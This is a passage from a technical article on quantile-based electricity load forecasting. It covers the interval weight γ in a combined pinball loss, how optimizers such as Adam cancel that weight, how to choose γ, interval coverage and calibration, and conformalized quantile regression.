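All these figures describe slopes, and the effect on forecasts is much smaller. Suppose the errors are normal with variance 1 and the model has ten predictors, measured from their averages, and is fitted to 200 observations. The intercept of the median line has a variance of 1.57/200 at any γ. The slopes add, on average, about 10V/200 to the variance of a forecast. The root mean square forecast error, including the random error that no model can predict, is then 0.8% lower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 2,000 observations, the difference is less than 0.1%. This gain shrinks as data accumulate,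 unlike the trade-off in the exponential example.

Sharing weights across quantile levels has also helped in practical forecasting. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) examines ensembles that combine the forecasts of many models. Giving each model a separate weight for each quantile level, instead of one weight for all levels, worsened the average weighted interval score because the extra weights added more estimation error than they removed by improving the fit.

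### When the spread of the errors varies

The gain depends on the assumption that the errors have the same distribution for all values of the predictors. *Communication-Constrained Distributed Quantile Regression with Optimal Statistical Guarantees* (2021) describes independence between errors and predictors as arguably too restrictive for quantile regression. It considers a more general model with error σ(x) · e, where e is independent of the predictors and the spread σ(x) can change with them. With one predictor x, slope β and spread 1 + cx, the q-quantile of the outcome has slope β + c · z_q, where z_q is the q-quantile of e. The median and the two bounds then have different slopes, so no shared slope is right for all three.

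Suppose that half of all days are calm, with normal forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 1 GW, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 2 GW. The model has a predictor for stormy days, but because all three outputs share a slope, the predictor can only shift them by the same amount. The model's best interval is therefore about ±2.6 GW on every day. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is 99% on calm days and 81% on stormy ones, whatever the value of γ. The interval terms don't harm the point forecast here because the errors are symmetric, so the two bounds' effects on the shared slope cancel out. With skewed errors, these effects generally don't cancel out, and the slope of the point forecast then depends on γ even with unlimited data.

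Recent work on composite quantile regression keeps the assumption of common slopes or relaxes other parts of the model. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (2025) extends the method to a wider family of losses. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) allows the error distribution to differ between the sites holding the data, but explicitly excludes slopes that depend on the quantile.

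A forecaster can test the assumption of equal slopes by fitting the quantiles separately and comparing their slopes. *Stationary Errors and Quantile Regression in Short Panels* (2026) reports a simulation in which the true slope changes steadily with the quantile order. With samples of 500 or 1,000, a joint test across quantiles always rejected equal slopes when the slope changed by at least 0.25 over the full range of orders. A test on a single quantile isn't designed to detect such differences, because it checks only whether the model fits at that quantile.

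A compromise between one slope and three is to give each quantile its own coefficients and penalize the differences between them. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) discusses such models and notes that sharing information in this way can greatly improve estimates, even for someone who cares about only one quantile.

### Shared layers in a network

A neural network with three outputs has both separate and shared parameters. In ES-dRNN, each forecast has its own weights in the final layer. If the inputs to that layer were fixed, the layer would be a set of separate linear models, and γ would have no effect on the best weights for the point forecast. γ can affect the point forecast only through the layers below, whose outputs have to suit all three quantiles, and through the two smoothing corrections, which move all three forecasts.

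The bounds have a modest influence on the shared parameters when γ is low. When all three outputs are at the right quantiles, the slope of the loss with respect to the point forecast always has magnitude 0.5. The sum of the slopes with respect to the two bounds has a root mean square of 0.316γ. This is 0.316 at γ = 1 and 0.095 at γ = 0.3, where it is about a fifth of the point forecast's 0.5. For a shared parameter that moves all three outputs equally, most of the gradient therefore comes from the point forecast, which fits the remark by Smyl and colleagues that γ is not a sensitive parameter.

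### How Adam cancels the weight

The choice of optimizer matters because networks rarely train all the way to the minimum. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter by the learning rate times the slope of the loss. For a parameter that serves only a bound, the slope contains the factor γ, so each update at γ = 0.3 is 30% as large as at γ = 1. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* that a loss weight under plain gradient descent is equivalent to a separate learning rate for that task. If training stops early, a low γ can leave the bounds undertrained. Longer training would remove this apparent trade-off between points and intervals.

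Adam, the optimizer behind ES-dRNN, works differently. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average M of the slope and a running average S of the squared slope. The size of an update is

learning rate × M / (√S + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If γ multiplies every slope by 0.3, then M shrinks to 0.3 times its value and S to 0.09 times. The square root of S also shrinks to 0.3 times, and the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba listed this property among the optimizer's advantages when they introduced it in *Adam* (2014). *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives the general rule that the size of an update follows the size of the gradient under plain gradient descent, but only the learning rate under Adam.

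Elich and colleagues worked out that, in a network with several tasks trained with Adam, a constant loss weight cancels for parameters that serve one task but not for shared ones. They checked this with a small network that had two shared layers and a separate pair of layers for each of two tasks. They multiplied one task's loss by ten and shrank the other's. With the shared layers frozen, Adam's updates to the separate layers were the same as without the rescaling. Under plain gradient descent, updates for the task with the larger loss were ten times as large at the start. When the shared layers could learn too, Adam's updates to the separate layers matched only at first, because the shared layers were learning different signals and the separate layers had to adapt to them. For the same reason, γ nearly but not exactly cancels for the weights that serve the bounds.

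For a shared parameter, γ affects the direction of an update more than its size. Suppose the point forecast's term gives a shared parameter a slope of +1, and the two bound terms together give it −2 before weighting. At γ = 0.3 the total slope is +0.4, so the parameter decreases, while at γ = 1 the total is −1, so it increases. Adam's first update is almost the same size in both cases because it divides each slope by its magnitude.

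### When the cancellation breaks down

According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the factor cancels exactly if ε is zero and the factor stays constant throughout training. A typical ε is 0.00000001, so it matters only when slopes are extremely small. When a slope equals ε, the update is half as large as it would be if ε were zero.

Changing γ during training has a much larger effect, because the running averages still reflect the old value. Suppose γ jumps from 0.1 to 1 while the unweighted slope for a bound stays constant. With Adam's usual settings, M adjusts within a few dozen steps, but S takes thousands. Updates to the bound's weights grow to about five times the learning rate after about 17 steps, then shrink back.

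Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, scales down the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the point forecast's gradient has length 0.8, and the bounds' unweighted gradient has length 2 and is at right angles to it. At γ = 0.3 the combined gradient has length 1, so it is not clipped. At γ = 1 its length is 2.15, and clipping scales every component to 46% of its size, including those for weights that serve only the point forecast. Adam would cancel a reduction that was the same at every step, but clipping acts only on some steps, so γ changes how much each batch of data counts.

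Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero to prevent overfitting, and one of its two common forms stops γ from cancelling. If the training program adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, the penalty's gradient doesn't contain γ. A low γ therefore makes the penalty stronger relative to the bound terms, so the bounds respond less to the inputs. If the program instead shrinks the weights in a separate step after Adam's scaling, γ still cancels.

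The opposite extreme is to give each term of the loss its own copy of Adam. Then γ cancels everywhere, including in the shared layers, as Elich and colleagues confirmed in their small network. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) says that scaling the gradients of individual tasks is ineffective in such a setup, and scales the learning rates instead.

These differences make it risky to reuse a weight from one training program in another. In Elich and colleagues' experiments on street-scene images, the best of several task-balancing methods under Adam was not the best under gradient descent with momentum. A γ chosen with one optimizer, clipping threshold and form of weight decay needs to be checked again when any of them changes.

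## How the weight is chosen, and what experiments show

The interval weight γ can affect the forecasts of a network with shared layers, so the forecaster has to choose it with some care. Smyl and colleagues set γ to 0.3 in ES-dRNN using a rule of thumb rather than an experiment. The rule is that the interval losses should add up to about 10–20% of the point forecast's loss, because the point forecast usually matters more. They add that leaving γ at 1 would make little difference.

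Smyl and colleagues kept the same typical range for γ, 0.1 to 0.5, in their later model with dynamic attention, and took its other settings from ES-dRNN. Sriramulu and colleagues list a γ of 0.4, but their model had no bounds for it to weight. None of the three papers compares results across values of γ, so the remark about γ = 1 is the judgement of experienced forecasters, without published figures to support it.

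### Checking the 10–20% rule

The rule can be checked by calculating how large each term is when the forecasts are right. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, give the expected pinball loss at the true quantile y_q as

q · (E[Y] − E[Y | Y < y_q]),

where the last term is the average of the outcomes below the quantile. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this equals σ times the height of the standard normal density at the quantile. The result is 0.399σ for the median and 0.103σ for each bound of a 90% interval.

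The two bounds together therefore have an expected loss of 0.206σ before weighting, or 52% of the median's. Multiplying by γ = 0.3 reduces this to 15.5%, in the middle of the rule's 10–20% range. Typical values of γ, from 0.1 to 0.5, give 5% to 26%, a wider range than the rule's.

The shares depend heavily on the nominal coverage of the interval.

| Interval | Expected loss of each bound | Share at γ = 0.3 | Share at γ = 1 | γ for a share of 10–20% |
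|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.318σ | 48% | 159% | 0.06–0.13 |
| 80% | 0.175σ | 26% | 88% | 0.11–0.23 |
| 90% | 0.103σ | 15.5% | 52% | 0.19–0.39 |
| 95% | 0.058σ | 9% | 29% | 0.34–0.68 |
| 99% | 0.014σ | 2% | 7% | 1.4–2.8 |

If a forecaster copies γ = 0.3 from the electricity models and asks for a 99% interval, the bounds contribute almost nothing to the loss. The shape of the distribution has less effect on their share. For a 90% interval and γ = 0.3, the share is 11% if outcomes are uniformly distributed, 17% if they are exponential and 20% if they are double exponential.

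But a term's share of the loss isn't its share of the influence on training. For nominal coverage 1 − α, the root mean square of the bounds' combined slope is γ√α. For a 90% interval this is 0.316γ, compared with 0.5 for the point forecast. If we choose γ so that the bounds make up 15% of the loss, γ is 0.29 for a 90% interval and the bounds' slope is 18% of the point forecast's. For a 99% interval, γ is 2.07 and the bounds' slope is 41% of the point forecast's. Applying the same rule to very wide intervals therefore gives the bounds much more influence on the shared layers.

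### Other formulas for a fixed weight

Brettin and Zanna wanted all quantiles to be equally accurate, so they made each weight inversely proportional to the quantile's expected loss. For a 90% interval and normal errors, this gives γ = 0.399/0.103 = 3.9, about 13 times the value in ES-dRNN. The two bounds together then contribute twice as much to the loss as the median. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) also derives weights that balance the contributions and are larger in the tails, but presents the derivation as heuristic.

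*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) suggests the opposite, that harder-to-estimate quantiles should count less. Its weights are proportional to f²/[q(1 − q)], the inverse of the sampling variance of a quantile estimate, where f is the density at the quantile of order q. With normal errors, each bound of a 90% interval would get 0.35 times the median's weight. The formula is meant for squared differences between predicted and observed quantiles, so it doesn't give a value of γ directly. The paper leaves a systematic study of the weights to future work.

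With normal errors and shared slopes, γ = 1.07 gave the most accurate slopes. The candidate weights range from about 0.3 to 3.9 because each formula is designed for a different aim. For example, a grid operator who mainly uses the point forecast has little reason to adopt weights designed for weather extremes.

### Joint against separate training

*Beyond expectation* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) compared one network trained for the mean and all the quantiles with separate networks for each. The joint network minimized the unweighted sum of the mean's squared error and the quantiles' pinball losses. Squared errors and pinball losses have different units, so this sum isn't the combined loss with γ = 1. Expressing demand in units ten times smaller multiplies the squared error by 100 but the pinball losses by 10.

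The two large datasets were taxi pickups in a 12-by-12 grid around Manhattan, forecast an hour ahead, and traffic speeds on nine road segments in Copenhagen, forecast five minutes ahead. Each dataset provided three months of data for training, one for tuning and two for testing. The table shows averages over repeated training runs.

| | Taxis, separate | Taxis, joint | Speeds, separate | Speeds, joint |
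|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 5.962 | 5.912 | 1.855 | 1.817 |
| Root mean square error | 8.580 | 8.528 | 3.583 | 3.557 |
| Total pinball loss of the quantiles | 2852.1 | 2857.3 | 55.25 | 55.33 |
| Quantile crossings | 292,022 | 408 | 81,810 | 0 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Average width of the 90% interval | 24.97 | 25.62 | 7.91 | 8.16 |

Joint training reduced the absolute error by 0.8% for taxis and 2.0% for speeds, and Rodrigues and Pereira report both reductions as statistically significant. The pinball loss of the quantiles rose slightly, by less than 0.2% in both cases, and the 90% intervals became about 3% wider. The clearest benefit was that the quantiles almost stopped crossing. One joint network took about 28 minutes to train on the traffic data, roughly as long as a network for the mean alone.

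Joint training also improved the quantiles when there was very little data. On 133 measurements from motorcycle crash tests, it lowered their pinball loss from 0.420 to 0.398 and the absolute error of the mean from 0.420 to 0.413. This fits the earlier result that the gain from shared parameters shrinks as the amount of data grows. When Rodrigues and Pereira made the networks more flexible and trained them for longer, the separate networks began to overfit and the joint one did not. Stopping the separate networks' training earlier might therefore achieve some of the same gain.

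### A search over quantile weights

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, come closer to testing γ. Their network uses 90 minutes of radar maps to forecast rainfall over the Netherlands for the next hour, and outputs the 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles. They fixed the median's weight at 1, tried different values for a common weight on the two upper quantiles, and chose 0.5 because it gave the median forecast the lowest squared error on validation data. They compared this model with networks of the same design trained only on squared error or only on absolute error. The last column of the table gives a score for heavy-rain forecasts, calculated as hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

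| Training loss | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Success for rain of at least 10 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0151 | 0.0424 | 0.059 |
| Absolute error | 0.0161 | 0.0348 | 0.092 |
| Three quantiles, median output | 0.0138 | 0.0345 | 0.117 |

The model trained on absolute error is the natural comparison, because it also targets the median and corresponds to a weight of zero on the upper quantiles. Adding those quantiles lowered the squared error by 14% but the absolute error by less than 1%. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that the upper quantiles help the shared layers learn more informative features.

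The way they chose the weight may also have contributed. Rainfall is strongly skewed, so a search that minimises squared error can select a weight that pulls the median output up towards the mean. The slightly lower absolute error suggests that any such pull did no harm here, but this evidence is weak because they trained each model five times and tested only the run with the lowest validation loss. The results therefore don't show how much the error varies between runs.

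Both extra quantiles lie above the median, so their gradients in the shared layers don't offset each other as those of a lower and an upper bound can. The experiment shows that extra quantiles can improve a median forecast, but not whether a weight of 0.3 is better than 1 for load forecasting.

### Weights learned from noise

A network can also learn the weights during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) developed such a method in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, for a vision network with three tasks whose losses had different units and scales. The network learns a noise level for each task, and a higher noise level reduces that task's weight.

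A version for pinball losses shows what this would do to γ. Give each of the three terms a scale s, and minimise the sum of

L/s + log s

over the terms, where L is the term's average pinball loss. The first part falls as s grows and the logarithm rises, so the network can't simply make every scale enormous. The slope with respect to s is −L/s² + 1/s, which is zero at s = L. The term's weight, 1/s, therefore settles at 1/L, and all three terms contribute equally.

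This is the same principle as Brettin and Zanna's, and it gives the same γ of 3.9 for a 90% interval with normal errors. The learned weights depend on how large the losses are, not on how much the user values the point forecast. The method's main advantage is also weaker here, because the three terms of the combined loss already have the same units.

### Weights that change during training

In *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*, Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025) tested several automatic methods for choosing the weight in forecasting. They trained N-BEATS, a neural network for forecasting single time series, with a loss equal to (1 − λ) times the forecast error plus λ times the forecast's instability. The instability term penalises changes in the forecast for a given month when the model receives one more month of data, so it does not involve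 prediction intervals.

Caljon and colleagues tested fixed weights, the noise-based method and several kinds of dynamic weighting, which changes λ at each training step. GradNorm adjusts λ so that the two loss terms fall at similar rates. Random weighting draws λ between 0 and 1, and their own variant draws it between 0 and a low maximum. The table gives scaled errors and instability for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition and 48,000 from the M4. Lower values are better.

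| Method | M3 error | M3 instability | M4 error | M4 instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stability term | 1.088 | 0.393 | 1.266 | 0.556 |
| Fixed λ, cautious (0.025) | 1.089 | 0.382 | 1.256 | 0.537 |
| Fixed λ, high (0.075 for M3, 0.275 for M4) | 1.088 | 0.352 | 1.274 | 0.364 |
| Noise-based | 1.172 | 0.145 | 1.526 | 0.146 |
| GradNorm | 1.122 | 0.226 | 1.299 | 0.324 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 1.174 | 0.165 | 1.354 | 0.224 |
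| Random, 0 to 0.20 | 1.082 | 0.349 | 1.257 | 0.460 |

The noise-based method made forecasts very stable but raised the M4 error by 21%. A likely reason is that a network can make instability almost zero by hardly changing its forecasts, and the method then gives the instability term an ever larger weight. Interval bounds are less prone to this, because their pinball losses can't approach zero while the outcomes remain uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to let an automatic method set the priorities. GradNorm also settled on weights of about 0.27 for M3 and 0.31 for M4, much heavier than the cautious fixed weight.

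Random weights with a low maximum did best overall. On M4, they matched the accuracy of the low fixed weight and reduced instability by a further 14%. But their average λ was 0.10, four times the fixed weight, and training ran for 23,808 steps instead of 14,415, so randomness may explain only part of the gain. On M3, they were only slightly better than the high fixed weight. Dynamic weighting also disturbs Adam's updates, so a fixed γ is the sensible starting point for the combined loss.

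### Why the combined loss can't choose γ

Choosing γ by the lowest combined loss on validation data is unreliable, because changing γ changes the measure as well as the model. Suppose every model gives the same perfect forecasts for normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The combined loss is then 0.399 + 0.206γ, so the smallest γ gives the lowest loss even though the forecasts are identical.

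| γ | Combined loss | Combined loss divided by 1 + 2γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| 0.3 | 0.461 | 0.288 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.202 |

The lowest γ appears to be best even though the forecasts are identical. Dividing the loss by the sum of the weights makes the highest γ appear best instead, because the bounds have smaller losses than the median and a higher γ gives them more weight in the average. The comparison has to use the same measures for every model, whatever its γ.

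### A tuning procedure

A reasonable set of values to try is 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with a separately trained point model and interval model as benchmarks. The validation data should come from a later period than the training data, and the optimizer, the training schedule and the bound orders should stay fixed. For each model, the forecaster then records

- the mean absolute error of the point forecast, if it is meant to be the median;
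- the interval score;
- the shares of outcomes below and above the interval;
- the number of times that the outputs cross.

Coverage alone isn't enough to evaluate prediction intervals. As *CLEAR* (2025) points out, it counts each outcome only as inside or outside the interval, although a flood far above a dam's design level does more damage than one slightly above it. The interval score also accounts for how far outside the interval an outcome falls.

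If the choice must rest on a single number, the weighted interval score is suitable because its weights don't depend on the γ used in training. When series differ greatly in scale, the forecaster should divide the score by each series' average level or compare models one series at a time. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which scores numerical forecasts in different units, compares models only within each question and never averages raw scores across targets.

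Each value of γ needs several training runs because the error varies between runs. In Rodrigues and Pereira's taxi experiment, the absolute error of the separately trained network had a standard deviation of 0.045 between runs, almost as large as the gain of 0.050 from joint training. If the error varied that much at two values of γ, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.064. Averaging the error over ten runs at each value would reduce this to 0.020. A forecaster who plans to average many copies of the model, as Smyl and colleagues do, should compare values of γ using such averaged models.

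Caljon and colleagues used two selection rules that can also be used to choose γ. The cautious rule is to choose the weight with the lowest validation error for the point forecast. The bolder rule is to choose the highest weight that doesn't clearly worsen this error, which suits a forecaster who also values the interval. On M4, the bolder rule still led to a test error 0.6% higher than with no stability term, so the final check needs data that weren't used to choose the weight.

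The point forecast and the bounds can come from different models. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) presents algorithms meant to produce forecasts that do well under every weighting of the pinball losses. One works on each quantile separately, giving more weight to the forecasters that have done best at that quantile, and then combines the results. Similarly, the median could come from a model trained at γ = 0.1 and the bounds from one trained at γ = 1. This requires a second model and may bring back some crossings. If results differ no more between values of γ than between runs, neither the second model nor a finer search is worth the effort.

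## Interval coverage and the quantile orders of the bounds

The quantile orders q_L and q_U determine where the bounds should lie, while the weight γ affects how strongly the bounds influence training. If the model can move each bound freely, the interval with the lowest expected loss contains a share q_U − q_L of outcomes at any γ above zero. Coverage stayed at 90% even for the symmetric interval around a skewed outcome, where a higher γ shifted the point forecast. A forecaster whose intervals contain too few outcomes should therefore adjust the orders before changing γ.

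For a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, orders of 0.05 and 0.95 put the bounds 1.64σ on either side of the centre. Orders of 0.035 and 0.96 put them 1.81σ below it and 1.75σ above it, which makes the interval 8% wider and raises its coverage from 90% to 92.5%. Its expected interval score for a 90% target is only 0.9% worse, so a forecaster who widens an interval unnecessarily loses little.

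### Results for 35 European countries

Smyl and his co-authors used wider orders of this kind in three versions of their load model, each time aiming for 90% coverage, with 5% of outcomes beyond each end. They arrived at 0.035 and 0.96 by experimentation for ES-dRNN, and used the same orders for ES-adRNN, the version with dynamic attention. The third version, from *Contextually Enhanced ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2022), has a second recurrent network that summarises demand in 18 countries and passes the summary to the main network. The table gives the results for 2018, a year that none of the models was trained on.

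| Model | Bound orders | Nominal coverage of these orders | Achieved coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-dRNN, average of 100 copies | 0.035, 0.96 | 92.5% | 90.14% ± 2.43 | 4.88% ± 1.29 | 4.98% ± 1.41 |
| ES-adRNN, average of 5 copies | 0.035, 0.96 | 92.5% | 90.18% ± 2.86 | 4.74% ± 1.47 | 5.08% ± 1.61 |
| Context version, average of 100 copies | 0.045, 0.975 | 93% | 90.51% ± 3.21 | 5.86% ± 1.85 | 3.63% ± 1.47 |

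All three models covered close to 90% of outcomes, falling short of the nominal coverage of their training orders by 2.4, 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The papers don't report the coverage that orders of 0.05 and 0.95 would have given, but it can be roughly estimated. If outcomes are normally distributed, ES-dRNN's lower bound should lie 1.81σ below the centre. Its miss rate of 4.88% corresponds to 1.66σ, or 91% of that distance. The upper bound reached 94% of its proper distance. If the bounds had fallen short by the same proportions with orders of 0.05 and 0.95, the interval would have covered about 87% of outcomes.

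The context version's intervals covered 90.51% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, but the misses were not split evenly between the two ends. Smyl and colleagues chose the version's quantile orders on data from 2016 and 2017, aiming for a miss rate of 5% at each end. In 2018 both bounds were slightly too high, so more outcomes than intended fell below the interval and fewer above it. An operator holding reserve plants for unexpectedly high demand was therefore safer than the interval implied, while one worried about surplus generation was less safe.

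### The spread between countries

Smyl and colleagues calculated coverage for each country, and the figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across the 35 countries. If so, ES-dRNN's coverage would be between 87.7% and 92.6% in about two thirds of them.

Some of this spread is due to chance. If misses in each of the year's 8,760 hours were independent, the coverage of perfect bounds would have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But misses cluster, because a forecast that is too low at noon is usually too low an hour later. If each day counts as one independent observation, the standard deviation is 1.6 points. If a cluster lasts two and a half days, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, about the same as the spread for ES-dRNN.

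Real differences between countries probably contribute too. All countries share one pair of bound orders, and the training loss averages over countries, so a network can reach the right overall coverage with intervals that are too wide in one country and too narrow in another. Smyl and colleagues found that the shape of daily demand changes about five times as much from one week to the next in Iceland, Luxembourg and Switzerland as in Lithuania, Poland, Germany and Ireland. The papers don't list coverage by country, so readers can't check whether the intervals were too narrow where demand is least regular. Separate orders for each country could correct such differences, but with a year or two of validation data they would partly fit noise.

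### Why intervals are too narrow on new data

Bounds trained on orders of 0.05 and 0.95 can cover less than 90% of new outcomes on average, even when the distribution of the data stays the same. Suppose a forecaster has 30 past outcomes and no predictors. The second-lowest and second-highest outcomes minimise the pinball losses, so they become the bounds. A new outcome from the same distribution is equally likely to land in any of the 31 gaps around the old ones, and 27 of these gaps lie between the bounds. Expected coverage is therefore 87.1%, whatever the distribution. With 310 outcomes it is 89.7%.

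A load model has far more data than this, but it also adapts its bounds to the hour, the weekday, the season and the past week's demand. Few past days resemble tomorrow in all these respects, so the model can overfit, setting its bounds too tightly around the outcomes in its training data. Manzoni and Baviera's conference slides on load forecasting, *Tailoring the Tails* (2024), illustrate this overconfidence by plotting coverage on training data beside coverage on test data.

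The bounds are also harder to estimate than the median because few outcomes lie near them. The standard error of a sample quantile is √(q(1 − q)/n) divided by the density at the quantile. For normal data, this is 1.25σ/√n for the median and 2.11σ/√n for the 5% quantile, about 1.7 times as much. Such errors reduce coverage even when they average zero, because outcomes are denser towards the centre and moving a bound inward excludes more of them than moving it outward by the same distance adds. If each bound has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3σ, expected coverage falls from 90% to 88.5%.

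Neural networks have a further difficulty with extreme quantiles. In *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*, Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024) built a network that can forecast any quantile, given its order as an input. They attribute the network's difficulty with extreme quantiles to activation functions that flatten out at extreme values, which weakens the gradient during training. They therefore drew the training orders from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, with about 46% of draws below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for uniform draws.

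Drift is a separate cause. Economic growth, new solar panels or an unusual winter can make next year's errors larger than those in the training data, or shift demand relative to both bounds. The tail results of the context version are consistent with such a shift, but a single test year isn't enough to establish it.

Averaging over an ensemble can move coverage in either direction. Suppose two copies of a model forecast tomorrow's demand as normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW, one with a mean of 49 GW and the other with a mean of 51 GW. Averaging their 90% bounds gives an interval from 48.4 to 51.6 GW. If the true mean is 50 GW, the copies' errors cancel and this interval covers 90%. If one copy is right, the interval covers only 74%. The averaged interval is no wider than either copy's own, so its width doesn't reflect their disagreement. Pooling the two distributions before taking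 quantiles gives a wider interval, from 47.7 to 52.3 GW. ES-dRNN and ES-adRNN had nearly the same coverage with 100 and 5 copies, which suggests the number of copies made little difference there.

Manzoni and Baviera propose changing the loss to counter overconfidence. With the two bound terms written as a width penalty plus a penalty for misses, they multiply the width penalty by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a single interval, this is the same as changing the quantile orders of the bounds. In a 90% interval the width penalty is 0.05 per unit, so λ = 0.3 reduces it to 0.035, the same as for bounds trained on orders of 0.035 and 0.965. In these terms, the orders used in ES-dRNN correspond to a λ of 0.3 at the lower bound and 0.2 at the upper bound.

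### Low loss and poor calibration

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2021) raises the broader objection that a low pinball loss doesn't ensure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The loss rewards narrow intervals as well as correct coverage, so a flexible network can achieve a low loss with poor coverage.

The earlier simulation, in which only one of two forecasters knew the mean of each outcome, shows how this happens. If the informed forecaster issues intervals of ±1.3, they cover 80.6% of outcomes instead of 90%, and their expected interval score is 4.42. The uninformed forecaster's intervals have exactly 90% coverage but a much worse score, 5.83. Someone choosing between the two by pinball loss would pick the miscalibrated intervals, which are the better starting point.

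When the information is fixed, the right coverage still gives a lower loss. If the informed forecaster widened the intervals to ±1.64, the score would improve to 4.13. The objection therefore concerns limited data and imperfect training rather than the target of the loss. However, the loss is so flat near its minimum that training and model selection can leave coverage several points off with little increase in the loss. The forecaster therefore has to measure coverage separately and, if necessary, correct it after training.

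### Right on average, wrong every winter

In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, coverage was right overall but wrong on both kinds of day. The same can happen with seasons. Suppose forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 GW in winter (a quarter of the year) and 1 GW otherwise, and a forecaster uses an interval of ±2.1 GW all year.

| | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage of ±2.1 GW | Half-width needed for 90% |
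|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 GW | 70.6% | 3.29 GW |
| Rest of the year | 1 GW | 96.4% | 1.64 GW |
| Whole year | | 90.0% | 2.06 GW on average |

The interval has the right coverage over the year as a whole, but every winter outcomes fall outside it in nearly three hours out of ten. Intervals with 90% coverage in each season would be slightly narrower on average, and their interval score would be 13% better. The score therefore reflects a fault here that average coverage doesn't show.

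Real load behaves similarly. Manzoni and Baviera show that the variability of electricity consumption in New England changes markedly with the season, even after they remove the seasonal pattern in its level. ES-dRNN receives the week of the year as an input, so it can learn to widen its intervals in winter, but its training data cover only two years.

Minimizing the pinball loss should give the right coverage in each situation, but a trained model may not achieve it. A forecaster can check by calculating coverage separately by month, by hour of the day and by country, allowing for chance variation. If each of the 90 days of a winter counts as one observation, coverage of 84% is less than two standard deviations from 90%, so it would take several such winters in a row to show that the coverage is wrong.

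Letting a forecast's tails vary with conditions can also save money. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast consumption minus local renewable generation. They described the tails with a distribution designed for extremes, whose parameters varied with the conditions. The forecasts were calibrated and sharper than forecasts whose tails had the same shape in all conditions. Using these forecasts also reduced the total reserve needed for a given level of risk and revealed high-risk periods that other methods missed.

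### Conformalized quantile regression

A forecaster can adjust the finished bounds instead of changing their quantile orders and retraining. The best-known method comes from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019). For a 90% interval, it works as follows.

1. Split the past data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the lower bound l and the upper bound u on the training set.
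3. For each outcome y in the calibration set, calculate a score, the larger of l − y and y − u. A positive score is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. A negative score means that the outcome was inside.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
5. For every new forecast, use the interval from l − Q to u + Q.

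With 19 calibration outcomes, Q is the eighteenth score. If Q equals 0.4 GW, a forecast interval from 19.0 to 20.8 GW becomes 18.6 to 21.2 GW. If the original intervals were too wide, Q is negative and the adjustment narrows them.

The method works because, if the new outcome comes from the same source as the calibration outcomes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the 19 calibration scores and itself. It is therefore among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. This argument does not depend on the distribution or on the quality of the network. Romano and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% for any sample size and, if no two scores are equal, at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1).

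This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 19 independent scores, true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so the adjusted intervals could still cover less than 90% of outcomes every winter.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 20 random splits each. A neural network trained on quantile orders 0.05 and 0.95 covered 88.51% of new outcomes without the adjustment and 90.05% with it. Quantile forests, which build quantiles from many decision trees, covered too many outcomes, and the adjustment lowered their coverage from 92.62% to 90.33%.

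The network's adjusted intervals were also narrower, with an average width of 1.40 against 1.49, in units of the average size of the outcome. One reason is that Romano and colleagues also tuned the bound orders, choosing those that gave the shortest intervals in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. The selected orders had a nominal coverage below 90%. The choice for ES-dRNN was the opposite, as no later step would widen its intervals.

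The standard method can leave more misses at one end than at the other. Romano and colleagues also give a version that adjusts each bound separately and guarantees the miss rate at each end, but it widened the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58 on average. A follow-up, *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019), found that the original method typically gives narrower intervals than a competing way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression.

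### Conformal methods for time series

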